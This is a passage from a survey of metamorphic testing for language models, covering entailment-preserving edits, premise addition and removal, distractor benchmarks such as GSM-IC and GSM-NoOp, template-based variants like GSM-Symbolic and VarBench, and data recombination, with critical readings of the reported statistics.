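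To tell whether a replacement keeps a true sentence true, the tester has to know which words each operator, such as "no", covers. Van Benthem's example is "Johan harmed no men and ladies". If "no" covers only "men", then Johan harmed ladies, and replacing "ladies" with "people" keeps the sentence true. If "no" covers both nouns, the same replacement may make a true sentence false.

Adding or deleting a modifier usually works like replacing a term. "Red car" is more specific than "car", so deleting "red" is safe in an upward-entailing position. But MacCartney and Manning note exceptions such as "former" and "alleged", because a former student is not a student and an alleged spy might not be a spy. Superlatives are another exception, since the cheapest flu vaccine need not be the cheapest vaccine.

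MacCartney and Manning treat the path from one sentence to another as a series of small edits. Their model finds the effect of each edit, adjusts it for the edit's position in the sentence, and combines the results. Two edits that each preserve truth also preserve it together. But if one edit generalizes and another adds detail, the original and final sentences may have no logical relation left to test. For example, "Some nurses reported errors" and "Some night-shift hospital staff reported errors" can each be true without the other. In simulations that combined randomly chosen relations, it took five steps on average to lose all information about how the first and last expressions were related. Testers should therefore change one detail at a time, or at least keep all the edits in the same logical direction.

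### Truth carries over in one direction

A replacement that keeps true statements true can still make a false statement true, so it does not justify requiring the same answer. If only a pharmacist reported errors, "Some nurses reported errors" is false, but "Some hospital staff reported errors" is true. An invariance test would fail a model that correctly changes its answer from "false" to "true". The correct relation is one-way: if the seed is true, the variant must be true.

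The same logic applies when a model judges whether a premise entails a hypothesis. An "entailed" label stays correct if the tester adds detail to the premise or removes detail from the hypothesis. A "contradicted" label stays correct if the tester adds detail to either one. A "neutral" label stays correct if the tester removes detail from the premise, but adding or removing detail in the hypothesis can change the label.

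A numerical answer can also depend on whether words are replaced consistently. Replacing "vaccine" with "medicine" throughout the clinic's story keeps the answer at 28 doses. If the story still mentions only vaccine but the question becomes "How many doses of medicine are left?", the answer is less clear because the clinic may have other medicines in stock.

### The MED dataset

Yanaka and colleagues built the Monotonicity Entailment Dataset (MED) to test this kind of reasoning. A program marked the direction of phrases in ordinary sentences, and online workers replaced the marked phrases with more specific ones, producing 15,339 sentence pairs. The rules determined the correct label for each pair, and three other workers independently judged each pair.

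All three workers agreed with the calculated label for only 3,354 pairs, or 22%. Some of the rewritten sentences were unnatural, which explains part of the disagreement. People also resist some valid inferences. For example, "I saw a dog" entails "I saw a dog or a small cat with green eyes", but nobody would normally draw that conclusion. A tester who relies only on the rules may therefore expect answers that are logically correct but that many people would reject.

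The researchers kept the pairs with full agreement and created more by swapping the premise and hypothesis in some of them. They then added 1,314 pairs from linguistics publications and earlier test sets, for a total of 5,382, of which 1,820 are upward, 3,270 downward and 292 non-monotone. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) notes that these classes describe the edited position, not the whole sentence. That paper's automatic tagger agreed with MED on 88% of pairs when it used the direction at the edited position, but on only 81% when it used a summary of the sentence. Both figures may be slightly too high, because the tagger's developers had revised its rules twice using MED.

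In 2019, BERT scored 83% on upward pairs and 23% on downward ones after training on MNLI. It also gave the same answers when the researchers changed "few" to "a few", which reverses the direction of inference. MNLI's training set contains only 77 downward inferences, so BERT had little chance to learn them. Adding about 36,000 automatically generated examples raised the downward score to 70% but lowered the upward score to 76%.

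### Adding a premise

In deductive logic, adding premises never invalidates a conclusion. If P₁, …, Pₖ entail C, then P₁, …, Pₖ and Q also entail C, because whenever all the premises in the longer list are true, so are those in the shorter list.

The answer to the clinic question doesn't follow deductively from the stated facts. The clinic could already have had some vaccine on Monday, or it could have given some away. Readers assume that nothing else happened to the stock. Adding "On Wednesday it lent 5 unused doses to a pharmacy" contradicts none of the stated facts, but it changes the answer from 28 to 23. If the seed had said that the clinic had no other doses and that nothing else happened to its stock, 28 would follow deductively, and adding the sentence about lending would make the story inconsistent.

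Reasoning of this kind is defeasible, or non-monotonic, which means that new information can overturn a conclusion that earlier information supported. ("Non-monotonic" is easily confused with "non-monotone", which describes a position in a sentence.) *Thinking Like a Skeptic* (Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues, 2020) introduces the idea with the standard example of concluding that X flies because X is a bird, and then learning that X is a penguin. *NLI under the Microscope* (2025) gives a more everyday example, in which people sitting around a table might be having a work meeting, until we learn that they are toddlers. In this task, an added sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely without settling it, so R can specify only the direction in which the model's confidence should move.

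Later premises can also restore a conclusion. If the pharmacy returned the 5 doses on Thursday, the clinic has 28 again. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) generate conversations in which each new fact may reinforce a conclusion, defeat it, reinstate it or leave it unchanged. They use invented words so that a model can't answer from prior knowledge. On questions about general rules with exceptions, GPT-5.1 was right 64% of the time in the easy conversations and 55% in the hard ones. Nearly all of the nine models did better when a new fact supported their current answer than when one defeated it. Some correctly reported that a fact weakened the conclusion but did not change their answer.

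An added fact is a safe distractor only if the answer stays the same under every reasonable reading, including readings that rely on unstated assumptions. The detail about the six examination rooms meets this condition, but a fact about the doses needs more care. Adding "It vaccinated 9 patients on Thursday" leaves the answer at 28, because the 12 doses used by Friday already include those 9. Changing "Thursday" to "Saturday" makes the answer 19. The Thursday version is valid, but some people would probably get it wrong.

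### Removing a premise

Removing a premise is safe only if it was redundant, meaning that the remaining text still determines the answer. In the clinic question "on Monday" is redundant. The number of doses ordered is not:

"A clinic ordered some doses of vaccine on Monday and had used 12 of them by Friday. How many doses are left?"

This question has no numerical answer. R now requires the model to move from 28 to a response that recognizes the gap.

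Whether a detail is redundant depends on what else remains in the text. If the seed says the clinic ordered 40 doses in 4 boxes of 10, the tester can delete either the total or the description of the boxes, but not both. Removing a detail can also leave the question answerable but change the answer. Deleting the sentence about the 5 lent doses changes the answer from 23 back to 28, because readers again assume that nothing else happened.

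*CogMath* (2025) illustrates the removal of a necessary premise with a problem about the price of a pair of boots. Two pairs of heels together cost five dollars less than the boots. One pair costs $33 and the other twice as much, so the boots cost 33 + 66 + 5 = $104. Without the clause about the five dollars, the prices of the heels are still known, but the price of the boots can't be calculated from them.

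The most reliable way to find a necessary premise is to generate the problem from a known structure. TreeCut, as *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) describes it, builds arithmetic problems from a tree of quantities and the relations between them. Cutting a link on the path to the answer makes the problem provably unsolvable. For existing problems, which don't come with such a tree, *Pause or Fabricate?* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) deletes one sentence that contains a number and then checks automatically whether the problem has become unsolvable. This check can be wrong. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), people judged 556 problems and rejected about 6% of those that a similar model-based filter had accepted as validly unanswerable.

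Tong and colleagues also rank the acceptable responses. The best is to ask for the missing premise, the next best is to give a formula with a variable for the unknown quantity, and the third is to say that the question has no definite answer. They count inventing a value as a failure, even if the model states its assumption. In the clinic example, "n − 12, where n is the number of doses ordered" is more useful than a refusal, but a scorer that accepts only "cannot be determined" would mark it wrong.

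Ordinary training can discourage such responses. Reinforcement learning on answerable problems alone rewards a model for reaching a definite answer, and after this training, Qwen3-8B's score on Tong and colleagues' benchmark fell from 22.8 to 8.7.

A tester can also add a premise to a question that is already unanswerable. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) does this with a problem that requires a total in dollars but gives no price. When the question begins "Given that Jones was born in Ohio", the model answers that the total cannot be determined. When it begins by supposing that Jones sells each item for $3, the model answers $42. The paper counts this as a failure because the price is invented, although $42 seems a reasonable answer when the price is explicitly a supposition. The failure is clearer in another of the paper's examples, where models attribute an invented premise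 to the source passage.

### Abstraction chains

An abstraction chain is a series of statements in which each one follows from the one before and says less. Goren and colleagues give this example:

1. Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, Poland.
2. Marie Curie was born in Poland.
3. Marie Curie was born in Europe.

Dates work similarly, from "March 3, 1920" through "March 1920", "1920" and "the 1920s" to "the 20th century".

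Goren and colleagues use these chains to make a model's answers more reliable, a method they call selective abstraction. The model splits its answer into single claims and gives each a confidence score. If a claim scores below a chosen threshold, the model writes a chain of more general versions and keeps the most specific one that scores above the threshold. One of their motivating examples is a 2023 demonstration in which Google's chatbot Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. The statement would have been true without "very first".

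A chain can also be used to test a model without an answer key, because each statement is at least as probable as the one before it. A model that is 80% confident in "Warsaw" should be at least 80% confident in "Poland". If its confidence falls anywhere along a valid chain, the model has made an error.

This works only if every step in the chain is valid. Goren and colleagues checked 582 steps from 150 chains by hand and found 96.2% valid. Another 2.6% changed a different part of the claim, which made it unclear whether the new statement followed, and in the remaining 1.2% it did not follow. These 22 flawed steps affected up to 15% of the chains.

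Negation reverses the order of entailment. "Marie Curie was not born in Warsaw" does not entail "Marie Curie was not born in Poland", so a valid chain of negative statements has to start with Europe and end with Warsaw.

### Replacing names and numbers with variables

Replacing numbers with variables turns the expected answer into a formula, such as n − m for a clinic that ordered n doses and used m. In the boots problem, if the cheaper heels cost h, the answer is h + 2h + 5 = 3h + 5, which is 104 when h is 33.

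A wrong formula can pass if it is checked only at the original numbers. When n is 40 and m is 12, the wrong formulas n − 12 and 2m + 4 both give the correct answer, 28. Testing several other values would catch such errors and would also let the scorer accept equivalent formulas such as −m + n. The values have to make sense in the story, so here they must be whole numbers with n at least as large as m.

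Each independent quantity needs its own variable. If a problem mentions 12 doses and 12 nurses, using m for both would add the premise that the two numbers are always equal. Some numbers should stay as numbers, such as the 7 in a problem that converts weeks to days.

Names are easier to replace when the text contains everything needed to answer the question. In an arithmetic problem, "Person A" can replace a character's name as long as different people get different labels. But if the question is where Marie Curie was born, replacing her name with "Person A" removes the only clue to the answer. The correct response then changes in the same way as when a tester deletes a necessary premise.

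### Expected relations for each operation

| Operation | Expected relation | Main condition or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Wordier restatement | Same answer | Seed and variant entail each other |
| Compression without loss | Same answer | Seed and variant entail each other |
| Adding an irrelevant fact | Same answer | The fact must not upset an unstated assumption |
| Adding a relevant fact | A new answer, worked out in advance | The fact must not contradict the seed |
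| Removing a redundant premise | Same answer | The remaining text still determines the answer |
| Removing a necessary premise | A request for the premise, a formula, or "cannot be determined" | Readers may fill the gap with a default assumption |
| More general term in an upward-entailing position, or more specific term in a downward-entailing one | If the seed is true, the variant is true | A false seed can become true |
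| More specific term in an upward-entailing position, or more general term in a downward-entailing one | If the seed is false, the variant is false | A true seed can become false |
| Either replacement in a non-monotone position | None in general | The tester has to work out each case |
| Next step in an abstraction chain | True stays true, and confidence does not fall | Every step must follow from the one before |
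| Replacing numbers with variables | A formula that gives the seed's answer at the seed's values | Check it at other values too |
| Replacing names with labels | Same answer, with the labels substituted | The answer must not depend on knowledge about the name |

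## Experiments with expansion and abstraction

### Adding one irrelevant sentence

Many experiments with expansion add irrelevant information to a school arithmetic problem and check whether the model still solves it. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) builds a dataset called GSM-IC this way from 100 GSM8K problems. In one problem, Jeanne has some tickets for a fair and needs to know how many more to buy for three rides. One possible addition is "Jeanne's neighbor rides 8 kilometers to the bus station every day."

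The researchers generated the sentences from templates and varied three features. A sentence could be on the problem's topic or off it, like one about somebody's shoe size. It could mention a stranger or someone connected to a character, such as Jeanne's neighbor. Its number could be within a factor of ten of a number in the problem or its solution, or far outside that range. The researchers checked by hand that each sentence was acceptable English and did not change the answer. They ended up with 58,052 variants and used a sample of 4,000 in most of the experiments.

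The main model was Codex, an early OpenAI model. With one worked example in the prompt, it solved 95% of the original problems but only 72% of the variants. Topic had the largest effect, with accuracy at 63% for on-topic sentences and 81% for off-topic ones. Mentioning a connected person instead of a stranger lowered accuracy from 77% to 68%, and using a number of similar size lowered it from 75% to 70%.

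The drop from 95% is probably somewhat inflated. Shi and colleagues chose the 100 problems because at least one of their prompting methods had solved them, so some of those successes may have depended on the exact wording. Any rewording could then have lowered the score, and the study didn't test a harmless rewording for comparison.

Codex solved only 6% of the problems with every distractor. This measure is strict because the sample had about 40 variants per problem. Even a model with an independent 97% chance of solving each variant would score only about 30%.

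In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap every two months, so a year's supply costs $48. The distractor is that her neighbor buys shampoo and moisturizer every 10 months. With one prompting method, Codex applied the 10 months to Maria's soap and answered $960. With another, it ignored the neighbor's number but counted one bar of soap a month and answered $96.

Distractor sentences that don't change the answer can still be odd. In another problem, Claire is 18 and Jessica is 24, and the distractor says that twenty years ago Claire's father was three times Jessica's age. He would have been 12 then, and 14 when Claire was born. A careful reader might well stop to check whether they had misunderstood something.

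### The NoOp questions

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) used distractors that are harder to dismiss because they describe the objects the model has to count. This set is called GSM-NoOp, after the programming term for an instruction that does nothing. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but Llama 3 8B and o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

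Every model in the study did worse on these questions. The largest drop, for Phi-3-mini, was over 65%, and o1-preview, one of the strongest models at the time, also declined significantly. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models had seen many problems in training where similar wording required subtraction. They also report that models often multiplied when a question mentioned a discount, whatever the context.

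Worked examples in the prompt generally did little to help. When the prompt included eight solved versions of the same question, with different numbers and without the extra clause, some of the weaker models improved a lot, but the others barely changed. Eight other NoOp questions, with solutions that ignored the irrelevant clause, made no difference to Llama 3 8B's score and slightly lowered Phi-3's.

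Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that language models match patterns instead of reasoning formally. The kiwi error illustrates this idea well, but the study doesn't test it against other explanations. The results also describe models from 2024 and earlier, so the 65% figure may not hold for current ones.

### Should a reader expect every detail to matter?

People usually mention things for a reason, and the philosopher Paul Grice included relevance among his maxims of conversation. School exercises tend to follow this maxim strictly and give few numbers that the solution doesn't need. So a model that tries to use the five small kiwis may be following a sensible convention that the tester broke. The word "but" adds to the problem by suggesting that the small kiwis affect the count.

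Human results would help to settle this. Shi and colleagues cite psychology studies in which irrelevant information made some children, and even some adults, worse at solving problems. But neither they nor Mirzadeh and colleagues tested people on their own variants, so we don't know how much human accuracy would drop on them.

Explicit warnings provide better evidence. Shi and colleagues added the instruction "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions." If Codex's errors came only from treating every detail as relevant, this should have fixed most of them. Accuracy rose from 72% to 78%, which recovers about a quarter of the drop caused by irrelevant information. The fraction was the same for a version of GPT-3.5. However, the instruction was mildly worded, and a firmer statement that one sentence was irrelevant might have helped more.

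When the researchers sampled 20 answers and took the most common one, Codex's accuracy on the variants rose to 88%. If the model had interpreted the extra sentence as part of the problem, it should have made the same mistake most of the time, and voting wouldn't have helped. Many of the errors therefore look more like slips than reasonable interpretations. The soap errors do too, since even a reader who assumes every sentence is relevant has no reason to think a neighbor's shampoo determines how long Maria's soap lasts.

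The objection seems right about part of the effect, and it is stronger for NoOp than for GSM-IC. Unfamiliarity may explain another part. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated problems from graphs of quantities and inserted distractors at controlled points. The distractors affected both the models' arithmetic and their choice of reasoning steps. Training on problems with strong distractors improved performance, including on problems outside the training distribution.

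A stricter test would pair each distractor with a similar detail that does change the answer. For example, Oliver has 190 kiwis if five of them are small, but 185 if five are rotten and he throws them away. A model that ignores every unusual detail would get the first version right and the second wrong. This is a real risk, because some of the errors on *Humanity's First Exam* came from overlooking the one detail that made a familiar puzzle different.

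### Separating content from length

Codex did 18 points worse on GSM-IC with on-topic distractors than with off-topic ones. Both kinds were single sentences, so length can't explain much of the result, although a longer text might be harder even if the added material is harmless.

*Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) makes a similar comparison with factual prompts. Before each prompt, the researchers placed text on a related topic, text on an unrelated one, or random tokens. Random tokens contain no facts for a model to misuse, so any harm they do must have another cause, such as the presence of extra text. In every model except Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, both unrelated text and random tokens caused a small but statistically significant fall in the correct answer's logit, the raw score from which a model calculates a token's probability. A lower logit doesn't always change the answer, because the scores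 of the wrong answers may fall as well.

Adding related text could improve a model's predictions. Given "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama 3.1 8B favored continuations such as "love" and "football". After a sentence saying that the primary language of Russia is Russian, it favored "Spanish". The added sentence says nothing about Argentina, but it shows that the expected answer is the name of a language. A tester who labels all added text "irrelevant" and averages the results may therefore be mixing helpful and harmful additions.

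### A ladder of severity

Measuring the effect of length also requires adding different amounts of text. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) applied seven families of perturbation, at up to five levels each, to the 100 GSM8K problems behind GSM-Symbolic. Two of the families are expansions in the sense used here. "Context interference" inserts irrelevant but plausible sentences, and "context load" adds on-topic material that the problem does not need.

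A language model wrote 5,673 candidate variants, of which 4,473 passed automatic checks. For both kinds of expansion, one check required the variant to entail the original. A variant can pass this check even if an added fact changes the answer, so Golsefid also had a model judge whether the new material was irrelevant or non-essential. The study did not compare these judgments with human ones.

The level of a variant depends on how much the text changed, not on what the tester asked for:

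score = 1 − 2M/T

M is the number of matching characters, and T is the combined length of the original and the variant. Suppose the original has n characters and the tester inserts k more without changing anything else. Then M = n and T = 2n + k, so

score = k / (2n + k)

Doubling the length of the text gives a score of 1/3, whatever the new sentences contain, so for expansions the ladder mostly measures length. Golsefid also says the distractors at higher levels are harder to distinguish from the real problem, but the score does not measure that.

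The table shows accuracy on the original problems and on three of the families. Each family's accuracy is an average that gives more weight to variants with higher scores.

| | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 98% | 94% | 89% | 72% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 97% | 95% | 68% | 73% |
| Non-essential padding | 99% | 93% | 65% | 78% |
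| Conflicting instructions | 87% | 74% | 69% | 56% |

Neither kind of expansion had much effect on o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash, but GPT-4o mini lost more than 20 points with both. Golsefid defines a model's collapse point as the lowest level at which its accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the originals. GPT-4o mini reached this point at level 1 for irrelevant sentences and level 3 for padding, while the other three models never reached it for either. Each kind of expansion has its own boundaries between levels, so level 1 in one may not match level 1 in the other, and the collapse points don't show that irrelevant sentences do more harm than padding of the same length.

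Phi-4-mini is the smallest and weakest of the four models, and it did no worse with added text, so GPT-4o mini's problem can't just be a lack of general ability. It could partly be a scoring problem, because the scoring program took the last number in the response when it found no answer in the requested format.

All four models date from 2025 or earlier, yet irrelevant sentences barely affected the better two on the same problems that Mirzadeh and colleagues had used. Golsefid's distractors may be easier to dismiss than those in NoOp, such as the small kiwis, so this isn't a direct retest. But it would be surprising if the much stronger models of late 2026 still lost a large share of their accuracy to one irrelevant clause in a school problem.

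Conflicting instructions lowered every model's score. These variants append instructions ranging from a mild suggestion to a fake administrator command, and the model is still expected to give the same answer as without them. This expectation is more debatable than those for the other variants, because a user who tells a model to disregard part of a problem may mean it.

### Filling templates with new values

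The simplest use of abstraction in testing is to turn a problem into a template and then fill in new values. In the version of the clinic question with n and m, each new pair of values gives an ordinary numerical problem, so the model never sees the variables.

Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates. They marked the names and numbers that could vary, gave each a range of values, and added conditions such as divisibility so that the answers would be whole numbers. Automatic checks confirmed that the original values satisfied the conditions and produced the original answer. The researchers also read 10 random examples per template and reviewed any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. They then drew 50 sets of values to make 50 versions of the 100-question test.

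The gap between the best and worst scores across versions was more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues consider this striking because the reasoning steps are the same in every version.

But how much variation should we expect? If a model has an independent 80% chance of solving each of 100 questions, the standard deviation of its score is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 4 points

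The best and worst of 50 such scores typically lie about 4.5 standard deviations apart, or 18 points, though differences in difficulty between the questions would make this smaller. A spread of 12 to 15 points is therefore unremarkable for a model that makes some mistakes, and it is not separate evidence of memorization. It does show that changing the values can change whether the model gets a question right, but the average score already implies something like this.

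For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the center of the distribution of scores on new versions. Memorizing answers from GSM8K would produce this pattern. However, all 25 models answered the same 100 originals. If those happen to have slightly easier numbers than the new versions, every model's score would shift in the same direction, so the 21 results aren't independent pieces of evidence.

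Others have raised statistical objections to the paper. *Towards more rigorous evaluations* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2024) used it as a case study in why researchers should test their conclusions statistically. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* re-evaluated 20 open models with a method that accounts for differences in question difficulty. It concluded that the reported drops are often statistically weak and partly due to biases in the dataset, although it identified some specific failures.

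Mirzadeh and colleagues tested the effects of names and numbers separately. When they changed only the names, the score on the original questions was close to the center of the distribution of scores on the altered versions. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy and increased the spread of scores. The result for names rules out the simplest form of memorization, in which a model needs the exact text of the question. But the experiment can't distinguish a model that has memorized the answers from one for which the new numbers are harder, because a model could still recall a memorized answer when only the names change.

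### VarBench and harder numbers

*VarBench* (Qian, Wan and colleagues, 2024) automated more of the work. A language model extracted the variables from each GSM8K question, wrote a template and a short program to compute the answer, and proposed a range for each variable. People had to correct about 60% of the ranges and 15% of the programs. In one problem, for instance, a robe takes some number of bolts of blue fiber and half as many of white, so the number of blue bolts must be even for the number of white bolts to be whole. The researchers also found seven GSM8K questions with wrong answers in the original dataset.

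Averaged over five draws, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 82% to 62% and Llama 3 8B Instruct's from 76% to 39%. Qian and colleagues see these drops as a strong sign that many models had trained on GSM8K's test questions.

Their own examples suggest arithmetic errors as another explanation. In one original question, Davos buys 2 shirts at $30 each with a 40% discount and pays $36. The new version has 52 shirts at $13 each with a 59% discount, and the answer is $277.16. Llama 3 set up the calculation correctly but computed 59% of 676 as 401.24 instead of 398.84. This multiplication error doesn't show whether Llama 3 had seen the original question.

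GPT-4o's drop on GSM-Symbolic was negligible, but it lost 20 points on VarBench. For GSM-Symbolic, Mirzadeh and colleagues deliberately chose number ranges close to GSM8K's original values, which Qian and colleagues did not do for VarBench. The studies also used different prompts, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, contamination of GSM8K should have affected both results, whereas harder arithmetic would mainly affect the VarBench result.

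Qian and colleagues also found that paraphrasing GSM8K questions without changing the numbers did not consistently lower scores. They take this as support for replacing variables, but harder arithmetic would produce the same pattern. They acknowledge that a model trained on the original questions may have learned the method well enough to solve the new versions, and that it's unclear whether to call that contamination or learning.

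For multiple-choice questions, Qian and colleagues replaced the answer options. The drops were much smaller, from 4% to 11% of the original score on ARC-Challenge. New options can introduce errors. For a question about which technology is the most recent, the correct alternatives include "electric car" and the wrong ones include "radio", but electric cars existed in the 1880s, before radio.

### Training on typed variables

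One way to remove arithmetic mistakes is to have the model write a program and a computer run it. Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues (2026) did this in *Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings* for GSM8K and for MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems. The variants differed from the original problems only in their numbers.

On GSM8K, all six models lost less accuracy between the original problems and the variants when they wrote programs than when they worked in words. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell by 25 percentage points when it worked in words (from 97% to 73%) and by 14 when it wrote programs (from 95% to 80%). This supports the idea that arithmetic explains much of the drop.

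It explains only part of the gap, so the researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and Arizona State University tested whether training could remove the rest. They trained two small models on GSM8K problems with correct programs. One version of the training used ordinary problems, and the other replaced names and numbers with typed variables such as "alice_books:int", which stands for a whole number of books belonging to Alice. If abstraction teaches a model to ignore specific values, the second version should have reduced the gap more.

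Here are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K. The last two rows are counts out of 1,121 problems, after rounding answers that had to be whole numbers.

| | Before training | Ordinary problems | Typed variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on originals | 83.6% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Average accuracy on variants | 69.2% | 74.6% | 74.6% |
| Gap | 14.4 points | 13.7 points | 13.7 points |
| Original right, at least one variant wrong | 431 | 213 | 212 |
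| Original wrong, at least one variant right | 167 | 87 | 87 |

Typed variables and ordinary problems gave nearly identical results. Both made the model far more consistent but barely changed the gap. The improvement did not carry over to MATH, and it nearly disappeared when the model worked in words instead of writing programs.

Zhou and colleagues' summary, that models "learn to fail the same way", seems too pessimistic about the GSM8K results. Training raised accuracy by about 5 points on both the originals and the variants, so the gap between them stayed the same. The number of problems where the model got both the original and at least one variant wrong also fell, from 137 to 115.

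Part of the gap also comes from errors in the answer key. The researchers estimate that about 8% of the GSM8K variants and 17% of the MATH variants have wrong answers. They report that removing these items changed the gaps only modestly, but 8 points would be more than half of Llama's 14-point gap. Another large part comes from failing to round, which is a real weakness but a much narrower one than an inability to abstract. For example, if a problem asks for the minimum number of books and the program returns 3.4, the answer is 4. Rounding such results automatically raised the trained model's accuracy on the variants from about 75% to 83%.

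This experiment used abstraction in training but tested the models on ordinary numbers, so it doesn't show how well they would do if asked for a formula such as n − m.

### Expanding and summarizing the same texts

Few studies apply expansion and abstraction to the same material. In *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*, Frank and Afli (2026) do so for embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers. Tests of these models include finding duplicate questions, sorting texts by topic and rating how similar two sentences are. Frank and Afli rewrite the texts in eight ways and assume that the original labels still apply. One rewrite expands the text, another summarizes it, and a third expands and then summarizes it.

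People rated samples of the rewrites for quality from 1 to 5. Expansions scored 4.4 and summaries 3.9, both above the threshold of 3. However, raters judged expansions only on whether they kept the core meaning, so an expansion could score well even with a lot of invented detail. "A man is playing a guitar" becomes a paragraph about a man beside a sunlit window with his eyes closed. A similar sentence, about a man who also sings, becomes a paragraph about a performer who may be in a city square or a tavern. The two paragraphs arguably describe less similar scenes than the two sentences did, so an embedding model may be right to give them a lower similarity score. Frank and Afli checked whether people's similarity ratings changed after the combined rewrite, and 96% changed by no more than one point on a six-point scale. They did not run this check for expansion alone.

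Whether expansion or abstraction hurts performance more depends on the model that writes the variants. The table gives averages for three embedding models on 19 English datasets.

| | Expansion | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3: average length relative to the original | 4.3 times | 0.37 times |
| Gemma 3: change in score | −3.9 points | −6.4 points |
| Qwen3: average length relative to the original | 1.9 times | 0.63 times |
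| Qwen3: change in score | −2.7 points | −1.3 points |

Summaries did more harm than expansions when Gemma 3 wrote both, but less when Qwen3 did. Gemma's summaries kept only about nine words out of 23, so they probably dropped details that the task needed. The amount of text mattered less for expansion. Gemma's expansions were more than twice as long as Qwen's but lowered performance by only about one point more. A claim that models handle expansion better than summarizing, or the reverse, therefore means little unless it includes how much text was added or removed.

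Expansion changed the ranking of models more than summarization did. With Gemma's English rewrites, expansion reversed the order of about 26% of model pairs on an average dataset, compared with 19% for summaries. On multilingual datasets, the figures were 28% and 11%. Some models improved on expanded texts. Llama-Nemotron-8B gained 2.5 points on English texts and 4.7 on multilingual ones, although its original scores were among the lowest.

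### Changed difficulty and missing information

An added fact that matters can make a problem harder as well as longer. Mirzadeh and colleagues illustrate this with the price of a 60-minute phone call:

| Problem | Cost |
|---|---|
| $0.60 per minute | $36 |
| The price drops to $0.50 after 10 minutes | $31 |
| It drops again, to $0.30, after 25 minutes | $24 |
| Bills over $10 also get a 25% discount | $18 |

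Each row adds a clause to the problem above it, and every model's accuracy fell with each added clause. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that accuracy fell faster than the number of reasoning steps rose, which they consider a sign of pattern matching. But they also note that a clause need not add exactly one step, so it is hard to say how fast accuracy should fall. People would presumably also make more mistakes on the last problem than on the first, so the drop may only reflect difficulty.

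Distractors partly avoid this problem because they don't change the solution. They test whether a model can tell which facts it needs, but like syntactic rewrites, they keep the original numbers and so can't expose a memorized answer. Drawing new values can expose one, but a redrawn problem normally contains only the necessary facts, so it doesn't test whether a model gets distracted. The NoOp templates combine the two methods, which tests for both memorization and distraction but makes a failure harder to explain.

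A different weakness of removing text is that a summary may drop a necessary premise. Golsefid removed such premises on purpose, and all four models scored between 92% and 95% for recognizing that they could not answer the resulting questions. They did much worse on questions that rest on an impossible premise, where the three commercial models scored 7% to 8% and Phi-4-mini scored 47%. Usually they did the arithmetic and gave a number. GPT-4o mini graded all of these responses, including its own, so the exact figures are uncertain. Qwen3-8B's low score on the benchmark by Tong and colleagues suggests that models notice some kinds of missing premise less easily.

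## Data recombination

Data recombination builds a new input by combining parts of two or more existing inputs or by joining whole inputs. The tester works out the correct answer for the new input from the known answers to the existing ones. Unlike changes to a single input, recombination can test whether a model that handles two things separately can also handle them together.

### Exchanging parts and joining wholes

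Suppose the tester has the clinic question and this one:

"A school ordered 90 masks on Tuesday and had used 35 of them by Thursday. How many masks are left?"

The answer is 55. Putting the masks into the clinic's story gives "A clinic ordered 90 masks on Monday and had used 12 of them by Friday. How many masks are left?" The correct answer is 78, because the subtraction works the same way whatever the clinic ordered. This is like filling a template with new values, except that the values come from another example.

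The tester can also keep both questions whole. If one prompt contains both, the expected relation is

f(T(x₁, x₂)) = (f(x₁), f(x₂))

and the correct response is 28 doses and 55 masks. In a chained problem, such as the earlier one about the price of the clinic's remaining doses, the second question needs the answer to the first.

Exchanging parts of questions is riskier than combining whole questions, because a part can depend on the text around it. If one question describes a school that used 60 masks and another describes a clinic that used some of its 40 vaccine doses, moving the 60 into the clinic question would make the clinic use more doses than it had. Whole questions can also interfere with each other. If both mention "the clinic", a reader may assume they describe the same clinic and the same stock of vaccine.

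### A grammar for questions and answers

Jia and Liang (2016), in *Data Recombination for Neural Semantic Parsing*, introduced the method as a way to make more training data. Semantic parsing means translating a sentence into a logical form, a formal expression that a computer can execute. One of their datasets, GeoQuery, pairs questions about US geography with database queries. Here are two examples, with the logical forms simplified:

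- "what states border texas?" → bordering(texas)
- "what is the highest mountain in ohio?" → highest(mountains_in(ohio))

The method turns the training examples into a synchronous context-free grammar. Each rule of such a grammar writes a piece of the question and the matching piece of the logical form at the same time. At first, each rule just reproduces one training example. Three operations then create more general rules:

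1. **Abstracting entities.** The word "texas" appears in both the question and its logical form, so the program replaces both with the category STATE. The result is the rule QUESTION → ⟨"what states border STATE?", bordering(STATE)⟩. The other example supplies the rule STATE → ⟨"ohio", ohio⟩. Together they produce "what states border ohio?" and its logical form, bordering(ohio).
2. **Abstracting whole phrases.** The answer to the Texas question is a set of states, so the whole question can fill a STATE slot as well. The program strips the question word and writes "what is the highest mountain in states border texas?", with the logical form highest(mountains_in(bordering(texas))).
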